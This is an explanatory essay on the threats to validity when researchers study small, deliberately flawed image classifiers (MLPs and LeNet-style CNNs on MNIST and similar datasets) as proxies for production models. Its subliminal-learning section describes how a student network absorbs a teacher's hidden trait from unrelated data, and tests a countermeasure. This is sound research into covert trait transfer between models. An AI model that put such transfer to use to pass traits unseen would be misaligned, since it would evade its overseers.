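# Using small, deliberately imperfect image classifiers to study production models: threats to validity and how researchers address them

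## What the small networks are and why researchers use them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scan or the animal in a photograph. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training runs labelled examples through the calculation and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

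Large image classifiers are now used for tasks such as medical diagnosis and pedestrian detection in self-driving cars. Researchers who study how these networks fail, or who build tools to find and fix the failures, often experiment on a much smaller network, and quite often on one they have made worse on purpose. The smaller network is the *proxy model*, and the model or class of models the researchers want to learn about is the *target model*. A *production model* is a model in real use, along with the data pipeline, compression and monitoring around it. The worry is that a finding may be true only of the proxy.

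### Multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks

The plainest network in this line of work is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit in such a layer takes in every number from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, builds one for handwritten digits. It unrolls each 28-by-28 image into a row of 784 brightness values, connects these to 128 units, and connects those to ten outputs, one per digit. The parameter count takes a minute by hand:

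- 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights into the middle layer, plus 128 biases, makes 100,480.
- 128 × 10 = 1,280 weights into the output layer, plus 10 biases, makes 1,290.
- The total is 101,770.

For comparison, VGG-16, a well-known image network that an Oxford group released in 2014, has about 138 million parameters, over 1,300 times as many.

Unlike an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN) has a structure suited to images. It applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels under them and adds up the results. The sums form a feature map, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter. Pooling layers then shrink the map, usually by keeping the largest value in each small block, and one or more fully connected layers at the end turn the features into a label. The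 classic small example is LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1998, and "LeNet-style" describes networks with roughly this arrangement of layers. LeNet networks are now standard small models for research, but banks once used them in production to read cheques in cash machines.

In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) compared an MLP and a CNN on MNIST-1D, a synthetic set of short one-dimensional signals that imitate digits. The MLP classified 68% of the test signals correctly both before and after Greydanus scrambled the order of the points within the signals. The CNN's accuracy fell from 94% to 56% because its advantage came from the relationship between neighbouring points, which the scrambling destroyed.

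Convolutional layers need few parameters because they apply the same filters at every position. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) trains a digit classifier whose first layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3. That layer has 320 parameters (32 × 9 weights plus 32 biases), compared with 100,480 in the first layer of the tutorial's MLP. The whole convolutional network is still larger than the MLP, with about 730,000 parameters by the same arithmetic, some 590,000 of them in a single fully connected layer near the end. Researchers in this field call networks of quite different sizes "small".

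### The image collections

Four public datasets come up again and again.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
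| ImageNet (2012 competition set) | photographs of objects | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) |

MNIST takes its images from older US National Institute of Standards and Technology collections of digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It is so easy that very different models score almost the same on it. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but is harder. ImageNet is at the large end of the range, and one cropped ImageNet picture contains 150,528 numbers, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

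### Why work small

The first reason researchers give for using small networks is that they are quick and cheap to train. Greydanus writes that a strong MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code, under a minute of running time and a negligible amount of electricity, while the leading models of 2020 took months of training and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leading models now take far more resources to train. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, and that developers make some design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once.

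One training run is a poor basis for a scientific claim because training involves chance. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs that differ only in their random seeds produce different networks. When the network is small, researchers can repeat the training to account for this variation. Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, trained 90 weak classifiers for a single experiment on improving them.

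Researchers can also inspect small networks in ways that many production models don't allow. Qi and colleagues cut groups of filters out of trained CNNs to see which ones a given class needs. *Arachne* (2019) describes a method that repairs trained networks by searching for new values for a handful of weights in the last layer. An outsider who can only send pictures to a company's server and read the returned labels can do neither. König and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the parameter count secret, and that models with public weights often come without details of their training data. With MNIST, by contrast, a researcher can look at every training image, relabel a chosen share of them, or scramble the pixels, and know exactly what changed.

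Greydanus makes the general case through an analogy with genetics. Geneticists worked out the foundations of their science on peas, moulds, fruit flies and mice long before the Human Genome Project, and biologists still use simple organisms as "minimal working examples". Fruit flies are useful because their life cycle lasts only a few days and they need almost no food. Greydanus argues that MNIST plays the same role in deep learning, and lists several inventions that began as MNIST experiments before researchers scaled them up. These include convolutional networks, the Adam training algorithm, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

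The analogy also covers large experiments, since the organisers of the Human Genome Project used yeast and fly genomes to guide their analysis of the human one. The blog version of *Scaling down Deep Learning* likewise says it is not arguing against large-scale research, and recommends that researchers working at small scale always consider how to scale up. It also says that scaling up a system is a good idea only after researchers have isolated the causal mechanism in a controlled setting. This seems a reasonable account of how exploratory research gets done quickly, but it is weak evidence about any particular finding, because the list of inventions includes only those that survived the move to larger models.

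### Why work with a flawed network

These reasons apply to accurate networks too, but a well-trained classifier on an easy dataset makes very few mistakes, which is a problem for researchers who study mistakes. Aigrain and Detyniecki wanted to know whether a network's logits (its raw output scores, before a final step turns them into probabilities) look different when the answer is wrong. Their network scored 99.65% on the MNIST test set, so it got only 35 of 10,000 images wrong. They wanted 700 of each kind of misclassification to train their error detector and 2,000 to test it, so they pasted 7-by-7 black squares onto test images and kept the ones that the network then got wrong.

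The Arachne experiments tested a repair method, which needs errors to fix, so the researchers weakened the network by stopping training early, while accuracy on the training data was still below 90%. On Fashion-MNIST, the under-trained CNN classified 85.26% of the training images correctly, which leaves about 8,800 errors, including 818 shirts labelled as T-shirts. Full training raised accuracy to 99.81%. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers used a much larger pre-trained network, full training reached 100%, leaving no errors in the training data to repair. A method that claims to explain errors, or to pick out the test images most likely to expose them, is also hard to test on a network that makes few errors.

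Researchers also put defects into networks because they then know what each defect is and where it came from, and can check whether a tool finds it. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a system for testing neural networks, gives an example with two copies of LeNet-5, one trained on the original 60,000 MNIST images and the other on a version in which 30% of the nines were labeled "1". The aim was to detect the polluted data, and the results can be checked against the list of altered labels. There is usually no such list for a misbehaving production model, and engineers may disagree about what the fault is.

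Software engineers call a copy with an induced defect a *mutant*, a term taken from the older practice of testing ordinary programs by planting bugs in them. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) uses both artificial and real faults, and scores fault-finding tools by counting the matches between what each tool reports and the known fault. For some of the faults, further analysis found alternative correct answers, and some tools' scores changed once these counted. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), whose evidence comes from 38 programs with planted faults, acknowledges that mutants may not cover the full variety of real training failures.

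### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways a study can go wrong into four kinds, adapting a scheme from the social sciences. Many software-engineering papers use the same four, and some, such as *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026), call the statistical kind "conclusion validity".

*Statistical validity* is whether an estimate is reliable given the number of runs and test inputs behind it. Arachne's search for new weights is partly random, so the researchers ran it 30 times per dataset, each time on one randomly chosen misclassified image. It succeeded in 6 runs (20%) on Fashion-MNIST and 11 (37%) on CIFAR-10. Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 8% to 39% for Fashion-MNIST and 20% to 56% for CIFAR-10, so these runs are too few to conclude that repair is easier on CIFAR-10.

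*Internal validity* is whether the manipulation caused the difference that the researchers observed. In the DeepXplore experiment the manipulation is the false labels on the nines. If one of the two LeNet-5 copies had also trained for twice as long, a difference in their behaviour could come from either source, and the comparison would lose its point. (König and colleagues give a formal definition of the effect such a comparison estimates.)

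*External validity* is whether an effect found in one setting also holds in the setting of interest. After testing their error detector on the small MNIST network, Aigrain and Detyniecki repeated the experiment with a Wide Residual Network, a much deeper CNN, on CIFAR-10. They scored the detector on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the images with black squares, it narrowly beat two other methods in both experiments, but its score fell from 87.8 on MNIST to 69.8 on CIFAR-10. Because the network and the data changed together, we can't tell which caused the drop.

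The same study illustrates *construct validity*, which is whether researchers manipulated and measured what they were asking about. The question was about ordinary errors, but the images in the "errors" category were digits with a black square on them, so a detector that does well on those may be responding to the square. Using a larger network would not remove this doubt, because it would be classifying the same kind of doctored image.

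Papers do not always use the labels this way. For instance, Qi and colleagues list their choice of datasets as a threat to internal validity, but under the definitions above it would mostly be a threat to external validity. Reading the description of each threat is safer than relying on its heading.

For small imperfect networks, most of the risk is to external and construct validity. Researchers can address statistical problems with more runs, which take little compute, and internal problems with careful control, since they can set nearly every condition. But no number of small experiments can settle external validity. König and colleagues insist that researchers can check whether a result extends across scale or across training recipes (the architecture, data, settings and random seeds that determine how a model is made) only with additional experiments at the larger scale.

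They are less concerned about construct validity when a study substitutes only the model than when it substitutes the treatment or the outcome. Their main example, which doesn't involve a small model, comes from privacy research. Researchers often fine-tune an already trained language model on some text over several passes, because this takes less compute than including the text once in the original training. Repeated passes make a model memorise more, so these experiments tend to overstate how much private data would leak.

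König and colleagues write about large, general-purpose foundation models and do not discuss deliberately flawed image classifiers, but their reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to these classifiers. An induced defect, such as early stopping or false labels, is itself a substitute treatment for whatever actually goes wrong in the target, which brings back the construct problem. The proxy models they discuss also follow the target's training recipe with less computing power, whereas a LeNet-5 on MNIST usually differs from a production classifier in architecture and data as well as size.

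## Stating what the finding is supposed to show

Researchers can draw several conclusions from the same small network, some much easier to carry over to a target model than others. In an invented example, a shopping website sorts product photographs with a large classifier that it trained on several million pictures labelled by sellers. Sellers often tag shirts as T-shirts, and the engineers suspect that these wrong labels also make the classifier worse at recognising coats, even though the coat labels are correct. Retraining the classifier many times to find out would cost too much, so researchers train small LeNet-style CNNs on Fashion-MNIST, which has 6,000 training images of each kind of garment. They train 20 networks on the original labels and 20 more after relabelling 1,200 of the shirts (20%) as T-shirts. On average, the networks misclassify 12% of the test coats with the original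 labels and 17% with the altered ones.

After some follow-up work on the same networks, the researchers might claim any of the following:

- Wrong labels in one class can damage a network's performance on another class.
- The damage occurs because the network recognises shirts and coats by some of the same features, and the wrong labels weaken those features.
- Deleting suspicious training images repairs the damage better than retraining the last layer on a few hundred hand-checked ones.
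- Mislabelling a fifth of the shirts adds about five percentage points to the error rate on coats.

All four claims might be true of the small networks, but how the website's engineers can use the finding depends on which claim the researchers are making.

### The effect and the gaps around it

König and colleagues provide a notation that makes the differences easier to see. They write ψ for a training recipe, *a* for a treatment (a change to the recipe) and *y* for an outcome. The outcome with the treatment is y(a), and the outcome of the unmodified recipe is y(∅). The *recipe-specific treatment effect* is

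τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E is the expected value, roughly the average over many training runs. In the invented experiment the treatment is the relabelling, the outcome is the error rate on coats, and the estimate is 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05.

That estimate is for the small networks' recipe, ψ′, but the engineers want to know about their own recipe, ψ. In the appendix to their paper, König and colleagues call a proxy recipe externally valid if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). This condition is specific to one treatment and one outcome, so a network is never a good proxy in general. A LeNet-style CNN might work well for studying wrong labels but poorly for studying blurred photographs. Many users also don't need exact equality, since an engineer deciding whether to clean up the shirt labels may only care whether the effect is clearly above zero.

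König and colleagues distinguish validity across scale, where the proxy is a scaled-down version of the target recipe, from validity across model families. Proxies have a better record across scale alone. König and colleagues report that developers accurately predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But they also cite several reports that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. The invented experiment changes the images and the architecture as well as the size, so it needs both kinds of validity.

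It can help to put a third recipe in between. If ψ″ is a small version of the website's own recipe, trained on a sample of its own photographs, the total gap splits into two parts:

τ(ψ) − τ(ψ′) = (τ(ψ) − τ(ψ″)) + (τ(ψ″) − τ(ψ′))

The second bracket compares two small networks, so the researchers can measure it with little compute. If the effect already changes a lot between Fashion-MNIST and a sample of the website's photographs, they have little reason to expect it to hold in the full model.

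The induced defect may also differ from the real one. The researchers relabelled shirts at random, while real sellers presumably make more mistakes on shirts that look like T-shirts. In König and colleagues' terms, random relabelling is a *proxy treatment*, a′, which is construct-valid only if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ). They set the same kind of condition for a *proxy outcome*, which here might be the error rate on neat catalogue pictures when the website cares about sellers' snapshots. Both sides of each equation refer to the target recipe, so a better proxy network does not help satisfy either condition. König and colleagues admit that the line between external and construct validity can be blurry. They treat the issue as one of external validity if the causal question has stayed the same, and of construct validity if the substitution has changed the question.

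When a study substitutes both the model and the treatment, the two errors add up:

τ(a, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y; ψ′) = (τ(a, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y; ψ)) + (τ(a′, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y; ψ′))

Suppose that sellers' real mistakes raise the website's coat errors by five points, but randomly relabelling the same number of shirts would raise them by only two. The construct gap is then +3 points and the external gap is 2 − 5 = −3. The gaps cancel, so the small networks' result of five points is correct only by luck, and their result for the next defect would probably be wrong.

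### Claiming that something can happen

The claim that wrong labels in one class *can* damage another is true if it happens in even one network. The experiment has to be sound, with enough runs and no other difference between the two groups of networks, but the networks don't have to resemble the website's classifier.

Psychologists have argued for decades about experiments of this kind, in which students perform odd tasks in a laboratory. In *American Psychologist* in 1983, Mook defended them against the common criticism that their samples or settings are unlike real life. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise to real life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or they may find an artificial result interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Mook warned that a misplaced preoccupation with external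 validity leads people to dismiss good research.

This defence applies well to small classifiers. Suppose a theory holds that a network learns each class separately, so that errors in the shirt labels affect only shirts and T-shirts. The theory predicts the same coat error rate in both groups of networks, and a reliable difference between 12% and 17% counts against it. Because the theory is supposed to cover all networks, it doesn't matter that this one has no commercial use.

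Mook also pointed out that an artificial setting may strengthen a generalisation. For example, if a tool for finding mislabelled images failed on Fashion-MNIST, where the pictures are clean and centred and the researchers know every altered label, most people would want a good reason to expect it to succeed on sellers' photographs.

Still, claims of possibility are easy to overvalue. There are so many ways to build and damage a small network that a patient researcher can probably get most behaviours out of one of them, so the result is interesting mainly when it contradicts something people believed. Failing to find a behaviour in small networks is also weak evidence that larger ones lack it. König and colleagues note that an *emergent* behaviour, one that appears only above some size, by definition cannot be studied on proxies below that size. If relabelling the shirts had not affected the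 coats in the small networks, the engineers would have learned little about whether it does in their production model.

### Claiming a mechanism

The researchers need another experiment on the small networks before they can attribute the damage to shared features. They could take a network trained on the original labels, freeze its convolutional layers, and retrain only the last layer on the altered labels. If the coat errors no longer rise, the damage depends on changes in the filters, as the explanation requires. If they rise just as much, the last layer alone can produce the damage, and the explanation is doubtful.

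Even if the explanation passes this test, a large network has many more filters and might use separate ones for shirts and coats. To find out whether it does, the researchers would have to deal with a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott quotes Steel's account in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. People study a model (such as a rat) because they can't study the target (a human) directly, or can't do so fully. To justify applying a result from the model to the target, they have to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter to the result. But it seems they could only know this if they already knew how the target works, in which case they wouldn't need the model.

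One way to justify extrapolating from a model to its target is to assume that the two are alike until somebody finds a relevant difference. Steel calls this *simple induction* and finds it unsatisfactory. Trott explains that it would make extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they would be aware of the fewest differences.

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first works out the chain of causes in the model, then compares the model and the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Nobody could ethically run a trial to see which of the two humans resemble, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the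 poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells the resulting substance bound to DNA, and the same kind of mutation turned up in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, without having traced the whole process in a human.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, considers a cause that acts through a series of stages, where all of its influence has to pass through one late stage, a bottleneck. If changes in the cause still reach the bottleneck in the target, then any earlier differences between model and target were not enough to block the effect, and the researcher can ignore them. This supports the claim that the cause matters in the target, but not a claim about how much.

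The features that enter the last layer are an obvious candidate for the bottleneck in the website's classifier. If the engineers have versions of the classifier from before and after the company began to accept sellers' labels, they could check whether coats have become harder to tell apart from shirts in those features. But the features are a true bottleneck only if the damage isn't in the last layer itself, which is why the freezing experiment matters. Engineers who have both versions could also compare the two versions' error rates on coats directly, which looks like the extrapolator's circle again.

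In the aflatoxin case that Khosrowi recounts, studies had already found more liver cancer among people exposed to aflatoxin, but many people in the same populations had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Scientists needed to know which cause was responsible. The company may be in the same position. If it changed its cameras, software and product range at about the time it began accepting sellers' labels, a rise in coat errors has several possible causes, and a mechanism worked out on small networks gives the engineers something specific to look for.

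Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation, because both the suspected cause and its suspected effect have already occurred in the target. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither has occurred. Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. It reduces malaria only if people install the nets properly, and in some places people may use them for fishing. No statistics can show how people would use the nets in a region that has never had free ones. An engineer faces the same difficulty when asking what would happen if the website began to accept sellers' labels, because the present model carries no trace of a change that hasn't happened. The engineer could test the effect by fine-tuning the existing model on some wrong labels, but that is another proxy treatment.

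Khosrowi considers process tracing promising for attributive cases, but notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) also identify four difficulties in using knowledge of mechanisms to apply the results of medical trials to other patients. They say people often overlook these difficulties.

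Neural networks differ from laboratory animals in ways that make extrapolation harder in one respect and easier in another. Levy and Currie observe that biologists often justify inferences from a model organism by shared ancestry. LeNet-5 and a production classifier share only the parts that designers chose to reuse, such as convolution and training by small adjustments, which weakens the comparison with fruit flies that Greydanus draws. But an engineer with access to a trained model can read the value of every unit for any picture, and nobody can inspect a human liver that completely. Retraining the target usually takes a lot of compute, while inspecting it takes fairly little. The circle therefore seems less of a problem for a company that owns its model than it is in medicine, at least for attributive questions, but it is about as serious for an outsider who sees only the labels that the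 model returns.

### Claiming that one method is better

Suppose that deleting the training images with the highest error reduces the small networks' coat errors to 13%, while retraining the last layer on 500 hand-checked images reduces them only to 15%. These results could seem to justify recommending deletion to the website.

Grosse (2014), in *Which research results will generalize?*, argues that a result of the form "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" probably won't carry over. Datasets differ in size, noise and complexity, and computing budgets differ, so the best choice is likely to differ between a benchmark and practice. Grosse gives this as the reason Netflix never used the algorithm that won its public prize competition.

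Grosse thinks the nature of the trade-off between methods does hold up. Dropout, for example, reduces overfitting but makes training steps noisier. People can rely on that when they move to a new problem, though it doesn't tell them whether dropout will help there. The researchers in the invented experiment could similarly say that deletion needs no human labour but throws away unusual images that have the right label. A catalogue with many rare products probably has more such images than Fashion-MNIST does, so the trade-off favours deletion less there, and the ranking could easily flip.

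Like Greydanus, Grosse defends toy problems because researchers can run enough controlled experiments on them to learn why one method behaves differently from another. This is much harder with large systems. On an object-detection project, Grosse and a colleague replaced one software package with another that was supposed to solve the same mathematical problem, and performance collapsed. They took a week to trace the cause to a difference in when the two packages stopped. If a detail like that can matter so much, a comparison between two large systems built by different teams is hard to interpret. The essay is from 2014 and its examples are dated, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

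### Claiming a size

The claim that the false labels add five percentage points is the hardest to carry over, because it needs something close to the full equality τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). *unjustified generalization* describes a similar limit in social psychology, where many experiments are existence proofs that X can cause Y under tightly controlled conditions but can't tell us how much of a real-world phenomenon is due to X. Its example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when a negative stereotype about their group is on their minds. The effect appears to shrink as the studies more closely resemble real high-stakes tests.

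Mitchell (2012) lists common responses to doubts about external validity, including the argument that even artificial findings advance theories and the use of field studies to look for the same causal relation outside the laboratory. Of these two, only field studies help much in estimating how large the effect is there.

A researcher can try to correct for known differences between the proxy and the target. Khosrowi examines a version of this from economics, which in simplified form treats the outcome as

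Y = c + bX + gWX

where X is the treatment, W is some other factor that strengthens or weakens its effect, and c, b and g are constants. Each unit of X then changes Y by b + gW. In the invented experiment, let X be the share of shirts with a wrong label and let W measure how alike shirts and coats look, from 0 to 1. The observed effect is 0.05 for X = 0.20, or 0.25 per unit. Suppose that further runs with other garments give b = 0.05 and g = 0.4, and that W is 0.5 in Fashion-MNIST, which fits, since 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25. Colour makes the website's coats easier to tell from shirts, so W there is perhaps 0.25. The corrected effect is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.15 per unit, which for X = 0.20 comes to three points instead of five.

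Khosrowi objects that this corrects for only one of three levels at which the proxy and the target can differ. The formula accounts for a difference in W, but g may differ as well. If g is 0.1 in the large network, the answer is 1.5 points. The causal structure may also differ, so that the large network has separate filters for coats and there is no effect. To measure g in the target, the engineers would have to vary its labels and retrain it, which is the experiment they couldn't afford. A corrected number is probably better than an uncorrected one, but it relies on assumptions that the engineers can't test with the small networks.

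### Whether a good idea has to work on MNIST

Some researchers use small networks to screen ideas rather than to estimate an effect. One researcher on the subliminal learning project, discussed below, recommends an "omniscaling" mindset for choosing projects in AI safety. The researcher argues that future AI may look very different from today's, so a method worth developing should work across model sizes, subjects and ways of training, and therefore also on MNIST. On this view, a method that can't be applied to MNIST, or fails there, is not a good idea, while one that succeeds might be, and the researcher moves on to more realistic tests.

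Under this argument, success on MNIST is only weak evidence that a method will work in the target, which is sensible, but failure is strong evidence that it won't. This assumes that whatever works in the target also works on MNIST, which the argument's own author says is false. Good learning systems exploit patterns specific to their subject. Language models benefit from the variety and scale of human language and from its division into separate words, and MNIST has none of these features. A method that relies on such patterns will fail on digits but may still be excellent. The author still finds the mindset useful because it speeds up the search and favours simple, general ideas. One commenter agreed that starting small is often wise but thought MNIST was a bad place to start, and preferred a somewhat less trivial dataset.

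Dropping a method because it fails on MNIST seems defensible as a way to decide what to work on next, since a researcher has to discard most ideas somehow. But the failure is weak evidence that the method doesn't work unless there are good reasons to think the method doesn't need anything MNIST lacks.

### Subliminal learning on MNIST

Subliminal learning is a real case in which researchers reasoned from large models to small ones. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, writes sequences of numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on those numbers and comes to prefer owls as well. Cloud and colleagues then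 built a version with MNIST classifiers to test whether the effect was a general property of neural networks or a quirk of language models or of their own set-up.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that version with 100 random seeds. The network is an MLP with two middle layers of 256 units, which comes to about 270,000 parameters. It has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that stand for nothing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls the meaningless ones "ghost" outputs, and points out that they interact with the digit outputs only through the layers that both share. The procedure has three steps:

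1. The teacher and the student start with identical weights.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled MNIST images, using only its ten digit outputs. Its ghost outputs change anyway, because the shared layers change.
3. The student trains on 60,000 images of random noise, and learns only to match the teacher's three ghost outputs. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

Kitkana and Arora then tested the students on real digits. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, and the students averaged 55.28%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

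The MNIST result is strong evidence that the effect can occur outside language models. The network is tiny and handles no language, so no explanation that depends on language can cover all cases of the effect. A failure would have been much harder to interpret, because the MNIST version also changes the treatment and the outcome. It uses random noise instead of lists of numbers written by a model, and it measures the ability to read digits instead of a fondness for owls. For the same reason, the 55% figure can't be used to estimate how strongly a preference passes between language models.

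The mechanism is less settled. Each training step moves the student's weights in the direction that brings its ghost outputs closer to the teacher's. Kitkana and Arora compared this with the direction that would most reduce the student's errors on digits. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average was only 0.0075, but the value was positive at about 78% of the steps. To test whether this slight overlap mattered, they removed it from every update in which it was positive. The student still learned to match the ghost outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the overlap explains the student's accuracy on digits in this network, though Kitkana and Arora caution that the explanation may not extend to settings where more complicated effects of each step dominate.

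Blank and colleagues explain the language-model version differently. Telling the teacher to love owls has largely the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal values, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. In their experiments, subliminal learning occurred only under low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to the model, whereas the MNIST students are small networks trained in the ordinary way. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns the individual training steps and the other concerns what the student ends up with. But evidence for one in an MLP is not evidence for the other in a language model.

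The same experiment also tested a countermeasure, *liminal training*, which keeps the student close to its starting point early in training and then gradually relaxes that constraint. Its inventors had reported that it suppresses subliminal learning in small language models. On MNIST, the students still reached 48.97% with it, compared with 55.28% without it. With 100 seeds, the difference is probably real, but it is too small to count as suppression. A researcher who followed the omniscaling rule and tried liminal training on MNIST first would have dropped it before testing it on a language model.

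## Choosing the network and the data

A proxy can differ from its target in architecture, size, data and training. Once researchers have decided what to claim, they can work out which of these differences might invalidate the claim, but only if they know roughly how the target was built and trained.

### What production classifiers look like

Public evidence about production image classifiers is patchy because companies seldom publish their models or images. Some of the networks that engineers do describe are fairly small. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) studies two factory inspection systems, one for the printing on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. Both use ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN with about 12 million parameters, which gave the team better results than the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the same design. They started from a *pretrained* network,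 which had already learned from a large general image collection, and *fine-tuned* it by continuing its training on the factory's own pictures. They had only about 1,200 pictures for each product.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, made a similar choice for a prototype that sorts steel defects into six types. They fine-tuned four pretrained CNNs and selected MobileNetV3-Large, which has about 5 million parameters and comes from a family Google designed for phones. It classified 268 of 270 test images correctly (99.26%) and took 0.06 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. The images came from a public dataset, so the choice is evidence of what engineers consider practical, but not of what steelworks run.

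Phones have limited memory and battery power, so engineers often compress a model before installing it, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits. Cloud servers can run networks with a billion parameters or more, but companies often don't disclose their networks' size.

If the production model is a fine-tuned ResNet-18, the digit classifier in Aigrain and Detyniecki's experiment, with 730,000 parameters, is about a sixteenth of its size. That gap is modest, and pretraining, data and compression may well matter more. Abbassi and colleagues scored their models with F1, a single percentage that reflects both false alarms and missed defects. The popsicle-stick model scored 93.2% on validation images from the development phase and 45.7% on images from the production line. The bottle model's score fell from 93.3% to 76.6%. The team collected the production images during periods when the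 models were failing, so the production scores are not typical. But each network stayed the same size, so size can't explain the drop.

### Architecture

The most drastic simplification is to replace a CNN with an MLP. The two can respond differently to the same change, as in Greydanus's scrambling test, which hurt the CNN but not the MLP. Researchers call the assumptions built into a design its *inductive bias*. A CNN's design includes the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. An MLP has no visual bias of this kind, so it is risky to apply its results on shifted objects, hidden corners or small local flaws to a CNN.

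Researchers may also choose an MLP because it is simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests different activation functions (the non-linear step after each layer) with MLPs on MNIST and on pictures of house numbers. The paper's reason for using MLPs is that they have few other components that could interact with the activation function and complicate the analysis.

Much of the theory of deep learning is about MLPs, because their mathematics is simpler. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested whether MLPs are a good stand-in for the networks people use in practice. They knew of no published result for an MLP trained on ImageNet. They built MLPs from six or twelve blocks, each 1,024 units wide, with shortcuts that let information skip a block. The larger network has 124 million parameters, about ten times as many as ResNet-18. They shrank all images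 to 64 by 64 pixels and used *data augmentation*, which randomly flips, crops and blends the training images. They pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 12 million images in 11,000 classes after processing. They ran all of this on a single graphics card.

| Network | Pretrained | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks | no | no | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
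| MLP, 6 blocks | no | yes | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, 6 blocks | yes | yes | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| MLP, 12 blocks | yes | yes | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18 | no | yes | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

With pretraining, the MLPs matched ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets, but ResNet-18 was not pretrained, so the comparison favors the MLPs. On ImageNet they remained far less accurate, partly because ResNet-18 received the images at their original resolution. The MLPs also had trouble locating the object in the image. Averaging the larger MLP's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its ImageNet accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%.

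Bachmann and colleagues conclude that MLPs are a largely accurate proxy for modern networks. Their main evidence, apart from the success of pretraining, is that the MLPs' error fell predictably as computing power increased, following the same kind of curve as CNNs and transformers (the architecture behind language models, which in its image version cuts a picture into patches and lets them exchange information). The curve is

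E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞

where C is the computing power spent on training, E∞ is the error that would remain however much anyone spent, a and b are constants, and α sets how fast the error falls. They estimated α at 0.12, 0.25 and 0.35 on their three test datasets.

The MLPs needed more data, though. With 100 times the computing power, an MLP did best with about 5 times the parameters and 20 times the training examples, whereas earlier research recommends about 10 times of each for transformers. The MLPs also depended heavily on augmentation. Without it, an MLP pretrained on 12 million images reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while the same network with augmentation and no pretraining reached 75.4%. Studies that use an MLP to estimate how much augmentation helps a production model, or how many images it needs, would therefore probably get the wrong numbers.

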